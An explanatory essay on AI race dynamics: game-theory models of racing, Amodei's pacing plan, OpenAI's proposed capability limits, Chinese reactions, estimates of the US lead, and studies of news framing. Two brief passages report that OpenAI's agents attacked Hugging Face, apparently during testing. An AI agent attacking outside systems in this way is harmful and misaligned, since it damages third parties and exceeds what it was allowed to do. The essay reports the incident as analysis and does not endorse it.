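Whether danger is a reason to race or to stop depends mainly on the rival's intent and on how bad its victory would be. There is little public evidence that China has made building superintelligence a national goal. But someone who dreads Chinese dominance as much as extinction would prefer that the United States race even if they saw only about a 41% chance that China would build superintelligence if America held back.

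The example leaves out the benefits of AI, which would favour building it at some point. It also treats p as fixed, although a rival that sees others sprinting may start to sprint too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on others' choices, can model such reactions.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

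To each team, its own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At an enmity of 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. This is the same quantity as the 0.3 in the worked comparison.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level can be calculated from e and its lead in capability over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the second team. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and its success is worth 1 − e to the second team. The second team does better by overtaking if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe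 as it can without tempting the second team to overtake, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team would gain by abandoning every precaution. With that lead and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If enmity drops to 0.25, the safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. These figures are not forecasts, but they show how much hostility can matter even when the teams' skills stay the same.

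Enmity measures how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. Growing fear of disaster should therefore lower a person's enmity in this sense, while growing fear of the rival should raise it. People who tell the danger-and-race story encourage both fears, so whether they make a race safer or deadlier depends on which fear grows faster in their listeners.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if no team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if every team knows all of them. With five teams, the three figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. Information can add risk because a team that knows a rival is just behind has a reason to drop its precautions, whereas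 a team that knows nothing has to choose for the average case. But extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take chances, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field.

Armstrong and colleagues assume in this model that some team will build the AI anyway. Their results show what makes a race dangerous but not whether to enter one.

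In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft they marked as preliminary, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that learn more about a technology as time passes. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy a version it understands well, or deploy a more powerful version that is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster for both sides. They also found that more enmity never reduces the danger, but that a closer race does not always increase it. A state that is far behind, or only mildly hostile, tends to wait, and the danger rises if it catches up. A hostile state that is slightly behind may gamble on the more powerful version because it has no other way to win, so the danger falls if it draws level.

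### Arms races, prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

Rivals are in an arms race when they build up against each other, whether or not racing is in their interest. Two different situations can produce an arms race.

The first situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In the usual example, which Katja Grace described in Time, two enemies spend heavily on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but if one stopped, it would lose. The other situation is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they both wait for it, and either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather wait, but only if the other waits too, because a hunter who waits alone goes hungry. Rivals in a stag hunt race because they don't trust each other to hold back.

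The difference affects what could stop the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint is worthless unless something punishes whoever breaks it. In a stag hunt, each side wants to keep its promise as long as it believes the other will too.

Grace argued that AI may not be a classic arms race, because going fast may not serve even a selfish country, which does not win if it loses control of its AI. Whether speed pays off depends on factors including how much safety a slower pace buys, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. In the example in the last column of the first table, a country that joins the race becomes as careless as its rival, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.25, compared with 0.20 if the rival builds alone. A country that cared only about avoiding catastrophe should then stay out, even if the rival is certain to build.

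She also pointed out that the players and the public have different stakes. It may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it matters a great deal to the researchers and investors involved. So racing can serve a company's interests without giving anyone else a reason to want the race.

Two papers apply these games to countries. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) started from a prisoner's dilemma and revised its payoffs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one side. The order of the numbers in a column matters more than their size.

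| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Revised by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Stag hunt, from Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Two arguments that racing defeats itself

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the value of a race between both sides from 2 to 1. One reason is that if development runs twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping when a model fails them. And better engineering would not remove every danger. For example, governments would need political agreements to keep the loser of the race from starting a war, and these take time to negotiate however capable the AI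 is.

They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance. A one-step lead may be too small, and a rival that fell many steps behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre. Self-improving AI might open a large gap very quickly, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result.

With these revised numbers, a country that is sure its rival will hold back gains nothing by racing. But if there is any chance that the rival will race, racing is still the better choice, because its payoff in that case is 1 and the payoff for holding back is 0. The revised payoffs therefore don't favor restraint on their own, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also need their claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. They take no position on what to do about a rival certain to race whatever happens, because they think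 no such rival exists.

Katzke and Futerman go further and start from the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, then a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The rival might not attack if it had not noticed what was at stake, but then there would be nobody to race. It might also be unaware of how far the project had got, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or it might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

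They add that such a sudden advantage would require AI to improve extremely fast, which is when people would find it hardest to control. Even if people kept control, the few in charge of the system could overpower their own democracy as easily as a foreign enemy. This is why racing alone is worth only 2 in the table, compared with 10 for mutual restraint.

On these numbers, a country needs very little trust to hold back. If it believes the other side will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is better once q exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. But the value of 10 for mutual restraint is only illustrative. If it were 3, q would have to exceed one half.

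The argument works only against people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone who wants to lead in AI for ordinary economic and military reasons can ignore much of it. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

They also give an example in which a government would still build superintelligence. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of the superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate America. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back if an agreement could bring the 20% below 10%.

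The physicist Arthur Compton thought extinction would be worse than conquest. During the Second World War, some scientists feared that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Compton later said it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. Germany, the rival that had justified the hurry, surrendered in May 1945. According to Stafford and colleagues, the physicists were still worried about a catastrophe when they tested the bomb that July.

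### How much danger it takes to stop a race

Two models from 2026 suggest that the amount of danger decides whether rivals race or stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1 to a state, losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

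Under the first set of assumptions they plot, their formulas give two thresholds for C when the states are evenly matched. Both states race if C is below about 1.6, and each pauses even if the other doesn't if C is above about 8.9. Between these thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt, where each pauses only if it expects the other to. When the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Fear of catastrophe therefore discourages racing, but a government that considers catastrophe only slightly worse than defeat will race anyway.

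Roussel and colleagues also describe a case that should worry people who favour a pause. The leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the one behind races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Dung is also a co-author, so the academic case against racing comes from a fairly small circle. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' fear of losing control is growing, but some of their evidence is dated, including President Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump has since rescinded.

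Companies might stop racing even if they don't care about anyone's safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that want only profit and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race if that risk is low and pace themselves, without any regulation, if it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster progress on safety makes pacing more likely.

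A moderate danger can be worse than a large one, because it may be too small to stop anyone. Making AI somewhat safer could even restart a race. Stafford and colleagues give an example in which one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. If each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states can settle on safer versions. If better engineering brings that risk below about 17%, both always use the most powerful version, and the overall danger can go up. A large enough improvement still makes everyone safer, so this is not an argument against safety research. But it suggests that developers who treat a safety advance as permission to speed up can lose the safety they gained.

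### The reply that a rival may cheat

Defenders of racing can accept most of this and still say that a country cannot rely on a rival's restraint if it has no way to check it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a pause by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. In a stag hunt, too, the worst outcome for a player is to hold back alone. If a rival can cheat in secret, a government that trusts it risks its country's survival.

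Some work on pacing supports them. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their internal systems can do, because a firm that cheats can then build a bigger lead before anyone responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge of rivals' capabilities usually increased the danger, but the teams in that model chose once and could not react later. When rivals can respond to each other, they find it easier to hold back if they can see what the other side is doing.

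It would be difficult to verify that countries were keeping an agreement to stop. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Katzke and Futerman concede that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, since the same systems have civilian and military uses and inspectors would learn secrets. They think superintelligence is different because it would need enormous data centres, which other countries could spot from outside. But they accept that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. They also assume that a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI, which is doubtful because the companies pursuing superintelligence also sell AI to the public.

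An agreement needs penalties as well as a way to detect cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing one, beyond severe economic sanctions. They also consider a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which countries deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or attack any project that gets too far. This plan would not require trust, but they think it would work only for a time, and a country that misjudged what was happening in a rival's data centre might start a war.

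These are good reasons not to rely on promises or assume that a rival will copy unilateral restraint, but they don't show that racing is better. In the worked comparison, even if the rival is certain to build, racing lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 0.20 to 0.18, and slightly less care would cancel that gain. Racing has a large advantage only if the rival's victory would be terrible even without a catastrophe, in which case racing lowers the expected harm from 0.44 to about 0.25. The reply is therefore a much stronger argument for people who mainly fear Chinese rule than for people who mainly fear losing control of AI.

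How well countries can check on each other also depends partly on how hard they try. Fudenberg and Koh report that in 2026 over 1,300 computer scientists publicly asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace frontier AI. Anyone who would prefer mutual restraint but races only because nobody can verify it has a strong reason to want those tools built.

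## The argument for staying ahead in order to slow down

Some people argue that a country that cannot check whether its rival is holding back should try to get well ahead, then slow down when the work becomes dangerous and spend the extra time on safety. They offer this as an alternative to trusting the rival or racing at full speed throughout.

If its rival never changes pace, a country that is seven months ahead can stop for seven months before the rival catches up, or work at half speed for fourteen. Either way, it gains seven months for safety research but uses up its lead. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a country level with its rival has no room for precautions. A careful leader would therefore keep some of its lead in reserve and use the rest late, when there are dangerous systems to study.

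Whether this is an argument for acceleration depends on how the country gets its lead. If it speeds up, reaches the dangerous stage six months early and then waits six months, it goes beyond that point no sooner than it would have at its old pace. Its only gain is that the wait comes at the end, when it has better models to study. If it gets its lead by holding its rival back, for example with export controls (government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad), it reaches the dangerous stage no sooner.

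### Two versions from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and reach superintelligence soon afterwards, giving its owner a decisive military advantage. He concluded that the free world had to prevail over China. He also wanted a lead for safety. While AI was rapidly improving itself, people would have to solve hard problems of control within months, and they could not pause to do so if a rival was close behind. He thought a lead of a year or two would allow a pause, but a lead of a month or two would not. One of his worst fears was that Chinese spies would steal the key model just before AI began rapidly improving itself, erasing the lead overnight.

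Aschenbrenner wanted to protect the lead with much tighter security and extend it with his trillion-dollar build-out. In his version, danger becomes a reason to hurry. The plan makes people safer only if whoever holds the lead slows down at the end, when the prize is closest. He expected the US government to be in charge of the project by then, so he was relying on it to slow down.

Amodei proposed what he called an "entente strategy" that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the benefits of AI. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear, if temporary, advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually even its adversaries would do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. In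 ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview from early 2025, he explained why he expected AI to bring so much power by asking listeners to imagine a country gaining 10 million people, each as able as a Nobel Prize winner in every field, who could among other things control swarms of drones.

The entente was a plan to use a lead to spread democracy. Amodei did not propose using the lead to slow down until two years later.

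### Amodei's plan of September 2026

By September 2026 Amodei no longer wanted to scale up quickly, but he still wanted to keep chips from China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he called for pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. (Employees of AI companies used the same phrase in an open letter.) Amodei thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying the dangers of AI on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn much more from current models. If slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, he wrote, researchers could greatly reduce the risk.

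He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts, for example from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, would work inside each company with much the same access as employees. They would check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
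2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need government help, including a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts such agreements between competitors.
3. **Global coordination.** Democracies would seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion piece by Aditya Sinha, describes four ascending levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level would limit how fast AI could improve itself, on the model of the SALT talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles.

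The steps make sense because the American lead over China belongs to several companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. If one of them slowed down alone, it would fall behind its American competitors long before China caught up. The second step would let the companies slow down together, and the first would let them check that nobody was cheating. A deal with China would provide more time than the lead itself.

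*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that, until there is such a deal, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei agreed with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expected the Chinese projects to run risks that American companies "are carefully preventing", and to be able to dominate democracies militarily if they got away with it. This is a generous view of American companies, since one of his two reasons for writing was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

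Amodei therefore asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against distillation.

The evaluators are the part of the plan that Anthropic has begun, and their independence is open to question. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Sinha objects that bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas a company would invite these evaluators in and could redact some of what they wrote. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

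### The two proposals of 30 November

Eleven weeks later Amodei outlined a law to cover the American part of the plan. It has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of frontier AI development in general. According to Diario TI, the law would let public agencies or licensed private testers block a company from training or releasing a model.

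The most concrete part is the speed limit, which would make a developer with a much more capable new model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build a successor. If AI could produce a better successor every month, a 60-day wait would stretch each cycle to about three months. If a new generation took a year anyway, the same wait would lengthen the cycle by only about a sixth. The rule is therefore aimed at runaway self-improvement and would slow ordinary progress much less.

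Amodei presented Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by at least six weeks as a first step, and said the company might wait longer if its safety and security work fell short. He also backed three export bills. The Business Times reports that they would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, tighten limits on the chip-making equipment China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers people who worry about China by saying that America has other ways to restrain it and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

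Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing.

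They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. But according to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A laboratory could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity while its models became much more capable.

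Altman and Brockman did not mention China or an American lead. They wanted shared standards so that developers "who exercise greater caution" would not fall behind. They left the standards to the laboratories, whereas Amodei wanted a law. In principle their plan would work even for a country with no lead, but only if every serious competitor joined. They did not explain how Chinese companies would be brought in. OpenAI has also backed the three export bills, so in practice it supports holding China back too.

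### Replies from Washington and Beijing

Two days after Amodei's September essay, Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States in AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

Trump's refusal matters more to this version of the story than to others, because only the government could make the whole industry use its lead for safety. In late November lawmakers were negotiating to add the export bills to defence legislation that had to pass before the end of the year, while Amodei's law on pacing was still an outline. If Congress passed only the export bills, the result would be an ordinary race in which America had a longer lead and no commitment to slow down. Still, Trump has not rejected every part of the plan. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, the two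 countries announced a dialogue on AI risks and a way to notify each other of incidents, although the status of both was unclear by December.

Beijing objected to the part of the plan that Trump might have liked. According to the English version of Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "spreading threat narratives" and provoking confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. An editorial in the same state-run newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi, but The Korea Times attributes it to the editorial.

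Xiang Ligang, one of the researchers Global Times consulted, made the more serious point that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. These aims conflict, but governments have pursued both before. The United States negotiated missile limits with the Soviet Union while restricting the sale of advanced technology to it. However, the Soviet Union already had a full nuclear arsenal when it agreed to those limits. China would be accepting limits while it was behind, and could reasonably suspect that they would keep it behind.

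Chinese experts also rejected the November proposals. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, said that "development is paramount". The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that he opposed curbing progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted the pace to be set by evidence and market forces rather than by powerful people with vested interests.

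They were less hostile to safety rules than Gao's phrase suggests. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which are similar to the systems that worry Amodei. Gong called for mandatory incident reporting and wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as an incident. A narrow agreement on AI that modifies itself therefore seems more promising than a general slowdown.

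The plan also sounds different to people on the other side of the race. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own specialist skills within a year. He reasoned that other companies would build the models even if he stopped, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu was thinking more about his career and the concentration of wealth than about extinction, but otherwise he told the danger-and-race story with an American company as the worse rival.

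### Too small a lead or too large

Some American critics think pacing would give up the lead. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that one way to win is to supply the model everyone else builds on, and that China is already ahead in doing so. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months. Amodei wants a model's owner to be able to withdraw it if something goes wrong, which is impossible once people have downloaded it.

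Leavy has a point about these models, since such rules could leave the market for them to China. But the lead that Amodei wants to use to slow down is a different one, in the most capable systems.

Bauschard accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but he warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". Beijing might then act against Taiwan or the American projects before the lead became durable. Triolo also described this danger, as did Katzke and Futerman. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) more bluntly accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War.

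A small lead provides little time for safety, and a very large one gives the rival a reason to attack. The danger also depends on what the rival thinks the lead is for. Beijing would have less to fear if American companies slowed down and outside evaluators confirmed it than if they used the lead to pull further away. But Beijing can also read *Machines of Loving Grace*, which gives military superiority as the purpose of the lead, and Amodei's assurances about safety may not outweigh that.

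Bauschard also accuses Amodei, not quite fairly, of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control but treating it as a controllable weapon when he discusses China. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei fears first that the Chinese projects will lose control of their AI, and then that they will dominate democracies if they don't. The main weakness in Amodei's argument is his confidence that American companies would do better.

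Sinha doubts that anyone could verify the third step, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference if China let them in. Until it does, American policymakers need to know how much time the lead alone would provide.

### What would happen to Chinese AI if America slowed

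In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published an estimate of how far Chinese models trail the American frontier. It starts from a finding by Epoch, a research organisation, that the gap has averaged about seven months. Epoch counts from public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, so the newsletter's author would add about two months.

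Much of China's progress depends on following closely. The author compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who "drafts", or rides in the leader's slipstream. They train on the answers of American models (a practice called distillation), copy methods that Americans have shown to work, and wait for expensive training data to become cheap. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half of that gap, leaving 6.5 months, close to what Epoch observed. The author concludes that China is 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States.

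These figures are less certain than they appear. The estimate for distillation rests on little evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, and other estimates vary a good deal. But the reasoning matters more than the exact numbers. By following closely, China makes up about half the lead that America's computing power should provide. If American progress slowed, China would have less to learn from and would probably slow somewhat too, even if it didn't want to.

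How much of the lead is lost depends on the kind of slowdown. In one kind, a government limits the inputs to AI development, such as computing power or the use of AI to do AI research. Amodei's waiting period is an example. ChinaTalk expects this kind to use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. A laboratory that gives up half of its computing power therefore loses much less than half of its capability.

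The Institute for Progress's figures can illustrate this. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, each of its four doublings adds about 3.25 months. The table shows where the American lead would settle if American laboratories used less of their computing power and Chinese laboratories carried on as before. The last two columns differ in how much China still gains from distillation.

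| Computing power American laboratories use | Advantage over China | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if distillation still recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

On these rough assumptions America could halve its effort and stay ahead, but a much deeper cut might use up the whole lead.

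In the other kind of slowdown, laboratories build at full speed but delay releasing new models so they can test them for safety. Suppose Chinese laboratories save six months by following American ones, and American laboratories hold each model for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories then can't learn from the latest six months of American models, and the gap between the best systems on each side stays about the same or even grows. The delay would cost American companies some revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

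Holding back releases protects the lead best but does the least to reduce the danger Amodei described. The company's most capable systems keep improving in private, where they can help build their successors. Systems can also do harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its companies without waiting for an agreement with China. Anthropic was more pessimistic in an earlier report on AI that improves itself, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. It wrote that a meaningful slowdown would require well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries" to agree. The two views are compatible if the slowdown is modest. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, supports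 ChinaTalk's view for small measures. It estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power, a lead worth one to two years, and judges the cost of safety rules too small to threaten that lead.

The present lead, whether it is six, seven or nine months, is too short for the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. To slow down for a year without China's agreement, America would first have to stop China from following so closely. That might widen the lead to 13 or 14 months, near the bottom of the range that Anthropic hoped for in its May paper. Even then, a full year's slowdown could leave almost no lead.

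Stopping China from following would be difficult. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their users' conversations as training data. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but a customer who uses the model to write software can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and Chinese laboratories can learn from that. ChinaTalk reports that a single Alibaba campaign in September, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks, involved 151 million exchanges with American models.

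Software is also where the gap between China and the United States seems to be smallest. Programming skill helps AI to build its successors and to break into other people's computers, the two dangers that persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. If American companies planned a slowdown around the average gap of six or seven months, China could catch up sooner than that in software, where the companies most need the time.

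## How news stories and interviews join danger to competition

Most people learn about plans like these from journalists rather than from executives' essays. A journalist can put danger and competition in one story without claiming that either is a reason for the other, and readers may make the connection themselves. Researchers have counted how often reporters present AI as a race and how often as a risk, but they have mostly counted the two separately.

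### What researchers have counted

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University produced two early studies of the race frame. One of them, *Mainframes*, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, the defence site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. It looked for descriptions of AI as a contest between governments or companies, in phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". The number of articles with such language grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

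The researchers also recorded why each article brought up the race. Most writers used it to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to argue for change or criticised the idea of a race. Because the total includes articles that call the race a myth, it does not show how many writers believed in one. The Americans who most often used the race to argue for change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Companies and defence officials stand to gain from more spending on AI, but they could still be right about the competition.

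For *Contending Frames*, CSET searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 in the LexisNexis news database. It looked for four frames, which it called AI Competition, Killer Robots, Economic Gold Rush and World Without Work. In 2020, Competition appeared about as often as the other three combined. Killer Robots had been almost as common as Competition in 2015 but was the rarest of the four in 2020. More than 95% of the articles used none of these frames, and many of those were plain financial reports.

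The two studies seem to disagree about whether the race frame was becoming more common. In the second, outlets for general readers converged on Competition while specialist foreign-policy outlets became more varied. That would explain why the race frame's share fell in *Mainframes*, because two of its three sources were specialist.

Neither study covers the danger frame in much detail. Killer Robots is the nearest match, but CSET's researchers associated it with the military use of AI, not with extinction or a loss of human control. Both studies also end before ChatGPT's release.

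Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A ‘New Arms Race’?*, came closer to studying danger and competition together. They examined how the Washington Post and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post portrayed the contest between the United States and China for leadership in AI. They used keyword lists, name-recognition software and manual analysis to find recurring frames in 3,055 texts. The newspapers broadly agreed on AI's potential but portrayed its risks and conflicts differently. The Washington Post seemed more critical of AI, while the South China Morning Post presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence. The comparison suggests that journalists covering the same contest can differ considerably in how much they emphasise danger, though one newspaper cannot represent a whole country's press.

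The best counts of news coverage after ChatGPT measure reporting on risk. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o model summarise every harm it found, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles, and then sorted the harms into six categories. Existential risk came fifth, behind societal risks, legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content, and cognitive risks, and ahead of environmental risks, so most reporting on AI's harms was not about catastrophe. The sample probably misses much of the best-known journalism, because paywalls and missing pages left the researchers with only about a quarter of the articles they tried to collect.

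In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) looked for the lesson of each news story instead of its subject. They collected 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and 4,000 articles on other subjects for comparison. Two AI models wrote the moral of each article in one sentence and reduced it to keywords. Human raters judged most of the keywords at least moderately relevant, but the two models ranked them rather differently.

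Compared with stories elsewhere, North American stories put more weight on morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, and less on progress, cooperation and competitiveness. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral. But North American news was more negative in general, and adjusting for that tone reduced the gap to 5 points. Within North American news, Piper and Pearman estimate that 33.1% of articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8% of articles on other subjects.

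American journalists may be covering the race in stories that a study of this kind would count as caution. "Competitiveness" is usually a word of praise, as in a story about a thriving industry, but a reporter who warns that China is about to overtake the United States may well leave readers with a moral about risk. Stories counted as caution need not be about catastrophe either, since one about biased hiring software would also count.

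The danger-and-race story is also hard to place on a scale from slowing AI down to speeding it up. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, they identify whether to slow down or speed up as one of three main debates about AI. They also cite four narratives that Gilardi and colleagues proposed for AI news: existential risk, accelerationism, immediate social risks, and a balance of risks. An executive who fears extinction and therefore wants to build first fits partly into each of the first two. Anthis and colleagues warn that nuanced positions are difficult to promote when people fall back on familiar frames.

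| Study | Nearest measure of danger | Nearest measure of competition |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, *Mainframes* | None | AI as a contest between governments or companies |
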